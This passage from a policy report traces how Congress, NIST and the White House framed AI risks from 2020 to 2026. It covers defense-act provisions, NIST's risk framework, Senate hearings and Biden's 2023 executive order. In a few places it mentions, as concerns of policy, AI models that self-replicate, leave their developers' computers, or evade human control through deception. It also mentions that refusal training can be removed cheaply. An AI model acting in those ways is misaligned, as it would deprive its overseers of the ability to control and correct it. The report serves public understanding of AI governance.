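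Section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 act gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The NSA had already opened one in 2023, but the statute meant that a later director could not simply close it. The center's first duty is to write guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques, which extract secrets from an AI system or manipulate it. An enemy might slip altered pictures into the training data for a drone's recognition software so that it mistakes a tank for a truck. The other duty is to promote secure use of AI by defense contractors and managers of national security systems.

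The law defines the threat narrowly, which is useful. It specifies the attacker's methods, the systems at risk and the people who need advice, and it assigns the work to an agency that already employs specialists in hostile intrusion. But a center with this mandate has little reason to investigate AI systems that fail without being attacked or that treat people unfairly.

### The fiscal 2026 act

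The largest recent batch of provisions came in the fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen on AI. The main ones fall under several threats:

| Section | What it requires | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1512, 1513 | A security policy for all the department's AI, and security standards for its AI contractors | Poisoned training data, tampering, theft, insiders |
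| 1532, 6604 | Removal of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from defense and intelligence systems | Dependence on, or spying through, Chinese software |
| 6601 | NSA guidance on protecting advanced AI | Theft or sabotage by hostile states |
| COINS Act | Limits on American investment in sensitive technology in China and other "countries of concern" | American money that strengthens a rival |
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing the department's AI models | Unreliable or unsuitable systems |
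| 1061 | Notice to Congress within 30 days when the department waives its policy on autonomous weapons | Weapons that skip the normal review |
| 6602, 6603 | Tracking and testing of AI in intelligence agencies | Error, unfairness, unlawful use |
| 1535 | A committee to plan for artificial general intelligence | Rivals' advanced AI, misuse, loss of human command |

The rules on Chinese AI are the most forceful, though accounts differ on which companies they cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes section 1532 as a ban on AI from DeepSeek, from the investment firm High Flyer that funds it, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes a ban on DeepSeek and its funder's affiliates,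 and a requirement that the Secretary of Defense consider restricting other companies in adversary nations. On Kraus's reading, AI from a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek stays available until the Secretary restricts it. The Secretary may waive the ban case by case for research, testing and certain national security work. In 2025 members of Congress introduced separate bills to extend such bans across the civilian government.

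By contrast, the provisions on error and unfairness leave most of the choices to the agencies. Section 6602 directs intelligence agencies to track the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness" of their AI. Fairness, the concern behind the bias bills, thus became law, but only as one of eight listed qualities and without a definition. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, considers the section a real advance because it puts the governance of intelligence agencies' AI into statute rather than leaving it to presidential policy alone. Toh also calls the framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which named unlawful discrimination as a risk and provided for independent reviewers. Under the same part of the act, agencies should not interpret the standards as authority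 to make vendors alter a model to favor a viewpoint. That rule responds to a different complaint about bias, the Trump administration's charge that AI companies build progressive opinions into their models.

Section 1533 is similarly loose. A team of officials must write an assessment framework covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles, but Congress set no minimum standard for any of them. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department does not have to finish assessing its major systems until January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users in the department each year, and the definition excludes systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful tools may have few users. A targeting program used by forty analysts could escape the assessment required of an email-drafting program used by thousands of staff.

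Section 1535 comes closest to addressing loss of control. It creates a committee of senior military and civilian leaders to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. The act does not define that term, although an earlier version described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision making "to the extent practical" and assess whether people could override an AI system through technical or other controls. It must also study how adversaries are pursuing such AI and how to defend against them.

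The committee has no staff or budget of its own to address these questions. It must meet at least every three months and send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and it expires at the end of that year. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had set it up by the April deadline, though the law did not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked the department in March for a briefing on its plans.

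The department's own priorities may matter as much as the wording. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI against the benefit of reducing security risks, but the department can satisfy that requirement on paper without reconsidering the position it has already announced. Kraus expects less friction over cybersecurity, where Congress and the department have similar goals.

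### Counting what Congress enacted

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, July 2025) analyzed 147 items that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and its findings support the impression that Congress has mostly legislated about defense. AGORA is an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam work with. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that they built it because such documents were multiplying without shared terms for describing them.

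An item in the archive is either a whole law or a distinct portion of a longer one that deals with AI. Annotators summarize each item and tag the fields it applies to, its governance methods, the risk-related concepts and harms it addresses, and any incentives to comply. An item can have several tags, and a second editor reviews them. The study left out incentives to comply because they rarely appeared in the items.

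The 147 AI items that Congress enacted come from about 24 laws. According to the first part of the study, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, 36 of the items come from 19 assorted laws, some of them mainly about energy or airports. The other 111 come from the five defense acts for fiscal 2021 to 2025, an average of about 22 each, with the most in the fiscal 2023 act. Defense acts therefore account for three-quarters of the items but only about a fifth of the laws. Neither share measures importance, because the NSA's security center and a pilot program for managing aircraft fuel each count as one item.

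For risks, the annotators' tags gave this order:

1. Security was the most common concept. More than half of the items with this tag dealt with cybersecurity.
2. Reliability, meaning that a system works normally under expected conditions over time, came next.
3. Safety, meaning possible damage to life, health, property or the environment, was third.

The tags do not match the four threat models exactly. The Observatory's examples of security include an instruction to protect military AI from tampering, which is about foreign adversaries, but also a review of products for protecting the department's mobile phones. Its examples of safety include a requirement that military systems work without GPS and a review of defenses against biological attacks that use AI, neither of which concerns an AI system that escapes control. The researchers attribute security's lead to the number of defense provisions,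 so the ranking describes what Congress passed, not necessarily what its members feared most.

The companion part of the study, also in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* series, counts governance methods. Congress mostly commissioned studies, provided support such as research grants and scholarships, required evaluations, brought officials and companies together, and told agencies to write further policies. It rarely set performance requirements, ran pilots or founded institutions. About twice as many items addressed risks in a system, such as poor security or bias, as addressed the harms that might follow. The harms addressed most often were to health or safety, to rights or liberties, and to infrastructure.

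Even some of the "evaluations" have little to do with danger. The Observatory's example of a conformity assessment, a check that a system does what its buyers specified, is a section on speeding up military purchasing in the fiscal 2024 act. Congress feared delay, so the section directs the department to confirm quickly that commercial products meet its needs.

The period begins just after the fiscal 2020 act, so the report on foreign deepfakes is not among the 147, and it ends before the fiscal 2026 act, which contains bans on DeepSeek. Including both would probably have raised the share of provisions about foreign adversaries.

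### The bills that members introduced

The bills that members introduced had a different balance. In *When AI Meets AI* (2025), in the journal *AI and Society*, the political scientist Heonuk Ha analyzed 204 of them from 2021 to 2024, 113 from the House and 91 from the Senate. Democrats sponsored roughly 70 percent. As Ha explained in the interview that forms part of the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), a computer program sorted short summaries of the bills into five groups according to the words they shared:

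- technology and innovation;
- government operations and the regulation of content;
- research and education;
- data and digital governance, including privacy and accountability for algorithms;
- health care and human services.

National security did not form its own group, but Republican sponsors stressed it more than Democrats, who leaned toward education and public welfare. Ha also scored each summary by counting positive and negative words. Democrats' bills scored as more positive than Republicans', and House bills as more positive than Senate bills.

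The topic groups are more informative than the scores. Ha chose the number of groups and named them, as the method requires, and acknowledges that summaries of 50 to 100 words can omit important details. Word counts are also a weak measure of how bills frame threats, because a summary containing the phrase "promote trustworthy AI and protect consumers" would probably score as positive even though the bill's purpose is to prevent harm. Democrats wrote most of the bias bills, so a positive score does not show that they were less worried.

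Together, the study and the Observatory's count suggest that Congress enacted AI proposals on defense more readily than those on other subjects. Members of both parties, but mostly Democrats, introduced bills on many subjects, while most of what Congress enacted concerned defense. The two counts cannot give a success rate for each subject, because one covers whole bills, the other covers mainly sections of larger acts, and the periods differ. Ha did find that very few AI bills passed.

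### Why the adversary framing passed

The annual defense act gave this framing a way through Congress that most others lacked. Axios' *What's inside the Senate NDAA for tech* (2024) quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, who expected individual committees to produce many smaller AI provisions rather than one "megabill". Even when Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI, both chambers overrode the veto within ten days.

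AI measures with other framings mostly failed to get into the annual defense authorization act. In late 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer worked on a deal to attach a package of AI measures to must-pass legislation. According to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024), they did not reach one, and few AI provisions of any kind made it into the final fiscal 2025 act. Those that did ordered pilot programs and government adoption of AI but did not substantially regulate it, according to Tikhonovsky's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*. A year later House Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 act but gave up for lack of support.

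The difference is partly explained by the armed services committees' control of the bill. They can add a provision on the Defense Department's use of AI on their own, but a provision on hiring, lending or consumer products usually needs the consent of the leaders of other committees, any of whom may prefer their own bill or no bill.

Agreement between the parties mattered too. The partnership of Langevin and Stefanik is better evidence of this than votes on the whole act, because they wrote and defended the AI provisions themselves. The contrast with other technology bills is also better evidence. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Republicans and Democrats split over the preemption clauses in the main child safety bills in the same month that the defense act passed. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2026 defense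 bill by 26 to 1, which the consulting firm ML Strategies called a rare instance of bipartisan consensus. In 2023 the Senate passed its version by 86 to 11, while the House passed its own nearly along party lines, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. These votes are weak evidence of the parties' views on AI because members were also voting on soldiers' pay and, in the House, on disputes over abortion and diversity programs.

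A rival explanation is that Congress finds it easier to instruct its own agencies than to bind companies, whatever the threat. The IOGAN Act, which named no adversary and passed as a standalone bill, supports this explanation because it only funded research. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have bound large companies, never left committee.

The history of the COINS Act helps separate the two explanations, because the act concerns China and also restricts private investors. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require American companies to notify the government of certain investments in Chinese technology. The chair of the House Financial Services Committee preferred sanctions on particular firms, and negotiators dropped the measure from the final fiscal 2024 act. President Biden had meanwhile ordered restrictions under emergency powers, and the Treasury Department wrote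 rules that ban some investments in AI and require notice of others. The fiscal 2026 act gave those restrictions a clear statutory basis and authorized $150 million a year for two years for the program. Congress did eventually bind private companies in response to a foreign threat, but only after the executive branch had done so, and more than two years after the Senate vote.

Groups with other concerns have also learned to use the defense bill. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation takes some credit for keeping the assessment framework in the fiscal 2026 act through the final negotiations, and counts the committee on artificial general intelligence among its successes. Both provisions had to be about the military's own AI to fit in a defense bill, so neither gives any agency authority over the companies that develop the most advanced models.

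## The National AI Initiative Act and NIST's risk framework, 2020 to 2025

One section of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The act is a mostly civilian research law inside the fiscal 2021 defense act. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and took most of its categories from the statute. Two administrations have since told the agency to add to the text or cut it. The framework is therefore a good test of how far a law's wording decides what an agency works on.

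### What Congress asked for

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* in the House that March. Their committee oversees NIST and the National Science Foundation, so they could write a bill about research and standards without entering the jurisdiction of the committees on lending or policing. It became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* that the defense act's effect on AI policy reached "far beyond national defense".

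In the *National AI Initiative Act*, Congress set four purposes: to keep the United States ahead in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using "trustworthy" AI, to prepare workers for the technology, and to coordinate the research of civilian, military and intelligence agencies. Only the word "trustworthy" covers preventing harm. In line with these priorities, Congress authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation and $391 million for NIST. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) presented the provisions as a matter of American competitiveness.

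The section on NIST, as it stands in the U.S. Code, set a deadline of January 1, 2023 for the framework. NIST had to develop it with companies and other agencies, keep it voluntary, and update it periodically. The framework had to:

- provide methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks;
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, among them safety, security, privacy, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, transparency, explainability, interpretability, validation and verification;
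- include case studies, and draw on international and industry standards;
- avoid requiring any particular product or service.

These twelve qualities are the closest the act comes to a threat model. They cover accidents, bias, and attacks on AI systems, but the section doesn't mention foreign governments or weapons. Congress left it to NIST to define all twelve terms.

Efforts to address bias had more success in the National AI Initiative Act than in bills devoted to the subject. While the Algorithmic Accountability Act sat in committee, Congress expanded NIST's mission to include supporting standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. It also gave NIST a year to write best practices for documenting datasets, including which populations a dataset leaves out. Joy Buolamwini had raised the problem of omitted populations with a NIST collection of faces in 2019. The law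 provides for measuring bias but does not prohibit selling biased systems.

A separate list in the same section covers research that NIST may support but is not required to, including the "control" of AI systems, their ability to withstand attacks, and any other area the director considers critical. The last item allowed NIST to support research on dangers that Congress had not named.

### From twelve words to seven characteristics

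NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023, twenty-five days late, after consulting through a formal request for information, three workshops and two drafts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) cites the 2020 act as its legal basis and lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, most of which come from the act's own list.

| Characteristic in the framework | Words in the 2020 act | What it means |
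|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Validation, robustness | The system does its intended job accurately, and goes on doing it when conditions change |
| Safe | Safety | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | Security | It withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparency | People can find out how it works and who answers for it |
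| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability, interpretability | People can learn how it produced a result and what the result means |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | It protects personal information and people's control over it |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness, bias | Its developers look for bias in data, in institutions and in human judgment |

The table has no row for two of the statute's terms, verification and ethics. NIST includes verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, in the testing it recommends at every stage. It does not list ethics as a separate characteristic.

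NIST added reliability, resilience and accountability. It had new authority for reliability because the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 put accuracy and reliability among the qualities that NIST should promote, in a subchapter that the U.S. Code titles *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future* (2022). Resilience and accountability appear in an executive order on the government's own use of AI that Trump signed in December 2020, and NIST acknowledges that the framework reflects that order's principles.

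NIST also changed "bias" to "harmful bias" and warned that reducing it does not make a system fair. A program might make equally accurate predictions for every group and still be impossible for a blind person to use. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy where data are scarce, and the loss may be greatest for small groups. NIST asks organizations to balance the characteristics for each use. It does not rank them, except to say that the others matter little unless the system is valid and reliable.

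### The four functions

The framework's core has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 72 more specific outcomes. A hospital could use them, for example, when deciding whether to buy software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

- **Govern.** Managers decide who answers for the software and write down how much risk the hospital will accept.
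- **Map.** Staff describe what the software is for, which patients it will assess, what its known limits are and whom a mistake could hurt.
- **Measure.** Testers check its predictions against the hospital's own records and compare error rates between groups of patients. NIST recommends that these people be separate from those who build or use the model. They go on testing after launch, because patients and medical practice change.
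- **Manage.** Managers decide whether to go ahead, which risks to deal with first, and who may override the software or switch it off.

Govern runs through the whole process, and the hospital repeats the other three as the software or its patients change.

NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. Laboratory results may not hold in a hospital ward, and the hospital may never learn how its supplier tested the product. NIST also concedes that the framework may not yet be of much use where nobody can say how much risk is acceptable.

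### When to stop

One passage in the framework is far stronger than anything in the 2020 act. When an AI system presents unacceptable risk, NIST writes, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST's examples include cases where serious harm is imminent or already happening, or where "catastrophic risks are present".

The statute's section on NIST does not contain the word "catastrophic" or any instruction to stop. While NIST was drafting the framework, outside researchers urged it to address very large harms. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Chaudhari feared that the United States and China might race to deploy AI cyberweapons without proper precautions. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence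 AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed wording and methods for including catastrophic risks in the framework. This work shows that the idea was available to NIST, but not that it led to the passage.

The stopping rule matters because the framework's ordinary method handles rare disasters badly. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. If an analyst simply multiplies the two, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people comes to one expected death, the same as an error certain to kill one person. Under the stopping rule, the presence of catastrophic risk is reason enough to stop, whatever the expected number of deaths.

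But NIST did not define "catastrophic", and it leaves each organization to set its own tolerance for risk, so a developer would judge whether its own model had reached the point at which it ought to stop. Later bills tried to close this gap by setting thresholds in deaths or dollars. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) explain that this is difficult because estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to give a wide range rather than the single threshold a regulator would want. They recommend wide safety margins, and their definition of intolerable risk covers mass discrimination as well as weapons. They argue that a narrow focus on what future models might do in the wrong hands would push present harms aside.

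### New risks without a new law

ChatGPT appeared two months before the framework did, and the framework has little on the particular problems of such systems. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told NIST to write a companion document for generative AI. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) came out in July 2024. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, which NIST suggests grouping roughly as follows (leakage of personal data belongs in all three groups):

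- **Malfunction:** false statements that a model presents confidently, dangerous or violent advice, harmful bias, and faults in components that a developer takes from others.
- **Misuse by people:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, easier cyberattacks, large-scale disinformation, abusive sexual images, and unhealthy reliance on a chatbot.
- **Effects on society:** environmental costs and the copying of protected works.

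The 2020 act's list does not include weapons, sexual images or copyright, and Congress passed no new law to add them. The act already told NIST to keep the framework up to date and let it consider properties beyond the twelve listed, so an instruction from the President was enough. In the same month, NIST's new AI Safety Institute issued a draft on deliberate misuse of the most capable models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which cites both the 2020 act's section and Biden's order.

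The research available in 2024 had found that language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers. NIST pointed out that an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, but it advised continued monitoring. It singled out specialized design tools for chemistry and biology, which might one day help someone invent new agents.

The profile's twelve risks do not include loss of control. NIST confined the profile to risks for which evidence already existed, and said it had not considered "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. The statute did not require that choice, since its research list includes "control". The working group that advised NIST had also limited itself to four subjects (governance, the labeling of AI-made content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents), so most of the profile's suggested actions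 concern those subjects rather than others, such as environmental impacts.

The profile outlasted Trump's revocation of Biden's order. NIST's web page on the *AI Risk Management Framework* still offered it in 2026.

### What the framework cannot require

No company has to use the framework. The 2020 act gives NIST no power to inspect a developer, demand a report or impose a fine. Federal agencies have no general statutory duty to use it either. Representative Ted Lieu proposed to create such a duty in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*.

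An organization that follows the framework still chooses its own standard. Two hospitals could buy the same sepsis software, and one could accept one missed case in a hundred while the other accepted one in ten. Both would have followed NIST's advice if they had written down their tolerance, tested the software and recorded the results.

Few people can say how many organizations use NIST's AI risk framework, because nobody has to report using it. NIST describes the framework as "exceptionally well-received" in the United States and abroad, but a company that mentions it in a policy document may have changed very little.

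The framework also depends on annual appropriations. The statute authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising 10 percent a year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, and nothing after that. Congress amended the section in 2022 to let NIST set up testbeds, facilities for finding out how AI systems fail, but did not extend the funding authorization. NIST's duty to update the framework has no end date. Congress can still fund the work, as it does for many programs whose authorization has lapsed, but NIST has to compete for the money every year.

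States have given the framework some indirect legal force. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as first enacted, offered a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations and followed the latest version of the framework or a comparable standard. A 2025 Texas law offers a similar defense to companies that substantially comply with the generative AI profile. When NIST revises a voluntary document, it can therefore change what a company must prove in state court.

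### The 2025 instruction to cut the text

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 named NIST in more than 25 of its recommended actions. One was to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

The instruction fits some parts of NIST's work better than others. The framework's Govern function calls for organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks, and NIST could delete that passage without changing the rest. The clearest discussion of misinformation is in the generative AI profile, which the instruction does not name. The profile's entry on environmental impacts concerns the computing resources that models consume.

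The statute limits how far such a revision could go. The administration may remove the three subjects because none is on Congress's list of qualities. But that list includes fairness and bias, and the law requires the framework to establish common definitions for them, so a version without them would conflict with the 2020 act unless Congress amended it. Opponents might struggle to get a court to intervene, however, because a voluntary document usually doesn't change anyone's legal rights.

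NIST has been slow to act on the instruction. Its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), presented at a briefing in March 2026, reported progress on many of the plan's other items, such as evaluating Chinese models and drafting guidance on tests, but listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead". In August 2026, thirteen months after the instruction, NIST's website still carried its *Executive Summary* (2023), including the sentences on inequitable outcomes, below a notice that a revised version was in progress.

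NIST can move much faster when it only has to change terminology. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence". By the next day, NIST had replaced "AI" with "SI" nearly throughout the page of its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*. The official notices do not explain why the framework has taken longer. The law requires NIST to collaborate with outside organizations on the framework, and other agencies, companies and states refer to its categories, so changing it takes more than finding and removing banned terms.

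### Why the framework has been easy to extend

One explanation is that Congress wrote a good mandate, which named broad qualities instead of particular technologies, made updating a permanent duty and let the director add subjects. As a result, NIST published guidance on weapons and cyberattacks nine months after Biden's order, under a law that predates ChatGPT. By contrast, the rules under the Algorithmic Accountability Act could have taken four years to bind any company.

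In April 2026, NIST proposed a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported that in August NIST issued a draft method for organizations to design their own AI evaluations. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a November report on handling incidents that arise from attacks, misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions" of AI systems. The phrase "unintended actions" comes closer to loss of control than the twelve risks NIST listed in 2024.

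NIST may have been able to adapt its framework because companies don't have to follow it. A company that dislikes a suggestion can ignore it, so it has little reason to sue or lobby Congress. If the suggestions in the generative AI profile had been requirements, NIST would have needed regulatory powers that Congress never gave it, and developers would have contested each of the profile's twelve risks.

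The second explanation accounts for more of what happened. Breadth alone would not have let NIST skip the public rulemaking and litigation that slow regulators with equally broad powers, such as the FTC. The additions of 2024 and the deletions the White House ordered in 2025 both came from presidential instructions under a statute that left most of the choices open. Such a loose mandate lets NIST respond to new evidence, but each administration can decide which evidence deserves a response.

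The statute's wording gave the framework most of its structure. It is also why fairness and bias should survive a revision under an administration hostile to much of the policy built on them. But the wording could not make a developer stop. The framework's passage on catastrophic risk has been only advice since January 2023, and a developer that reaches the point it describes is free to disagree.

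## Extreme risks enter Congress, 2023 and 2024

Four months after NIST published its voluntary framework, senators of both parties were discussing a federal agency that could block the release of an AI model. ChatGPT had made AI a subject that voters asked about, and the heads of AI companies had begun telling Congress that their products might one day cause harm on a very large scale.

### The May 2023 hearing

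On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry's methods. The Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a program in a copy of his voice. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal then listed dangers himself: disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and, as the "biggest nightmare", the loss of millions of jobs.

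Extinction came up almost by accident. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind and asked about those. Altman answered the question about jobs. After Marcus remarked that Altman had still not named a worst fear, Altman was given another chance and spoke of "significant harm to the world" that could happen in many ways.

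Altman was more specific about remedies, proposing that developers should need a license and pass tests before releasing models above some level of capability. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he also wanted a new agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and leave their developer's computers. Altman therefore raised loss of control at the first hearing, although the senators did not make it their main concern.

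Montgomery opposed licensing. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses and mandatory assessments that would include tests for bias. The dispute was about threat models. If the danger lies in how an employer uses a résumé program, the law can regulate the employer once the program is in use. But if a model could help to build a weapon, or could act by itself, somebody has to examine it before release.

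Marcus asked for a Cabinet-level organization, arguing that the risks were too many and moved too fast for existing agencies working separately. According to the official Senate record, Dick Durbin, the Democratic chair of the full committee, marveled that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them". Durbin doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough, and pointed out that an American agency would have no power over models built abroad. Even so, the law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrats Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

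### The extinction statement and the Senate forums

Two weeks later, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war but did not describe how extinction would come about, so people worried about terrorists with an engineered virus and people worried about an AI system that nobody can switch off could both sign it. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, also signed, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

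That fall, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" in place of ordinary committee hearings. Executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups attended. The December 6, 2023 session was titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

The four senators published their road map for legislation in May 2024. Roll Call found a single mention of existential risk in the road map and its accompanying material, a note that some participants at one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The road map left the regular committees to draft bills. No committee had extinction as its subject, so this made a bill on extreme risk less likely.

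### Licensing in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced a framework on September 8, 2023, without waiting for the forums, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

A one-page document from Senator Blumenthal's office proposes an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement power.

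The rest of the page covers most of what had worried senators in May. People harmed by an AI system could sue its maker, and the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts would not protect AI companies. Congress would ban sexual deepfakes of real people, limit exports of advanced models and chips to China and Russia, require companies to tell people when AI makes a decision about them, and restrict generative AI for children.

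The Hawley-Blumenthal framework mentions neither loss of control nor weapons of mass destruction. A license would depend on whether a company had the right procedures, and the framework sets no result that would make a model too dangerous to release. Two models with very different abilities could therefore qualify with the same procedures. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would first have to define the key elements of licensing. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for safety rules, nevertheless supported licenses for models like GPT-4 in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. In June 2024 the framework was still a proposal.

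### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, was the federal government's broadest framing of AI's dangers up to then. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text published in the Federal Register, opens by listing fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weakened competition and threats to national security. Its eight principles include the administration's promise not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people already denied equal opportunity and a commitment to manage the risks of the government's own AI.

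The duties on companies were much narrower than this list because a President needs a statute to bind private firms. For powerful models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President, among other things, collect information from industry for the national defense. No similar law let him make private employers test their hiring software, so on discrimination the order could mostly tell agencies to enforce existing statutes.

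Under the defense act, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
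- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

The third comes close to loss of control, although "permitting" leaves open whether the model does the evading or helps a person do it. The think tank CNAS (2023) treated all three as potential national security risks in its annotated copy of the order. Its annotator, Paul Scharre, explained that a model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone with a copy of the model could remove that training for a few hundred dollars.

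Developers had to report their training plans, their protection against theft and tampering, and who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any tests of help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication". The self-replication item was the clearest reference to loss of control in any federal requirement of the period.

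The reporting duty applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller specialized model might help to design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

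*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares the risks named in eight government policies from the United States, the European Union and China and in 16 company policies. It sorts them into 314 detailed categories, grouped into 45 broader ones and then into four classes: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Biden's order touched all four classes. It covered 20 of the 45 broader categories according to the study's chart, or 16 according to its text, while the European and Chinese rules each covered 23. Of all the documents studied, only Biden's order included the displacement or disempowerment of workers.

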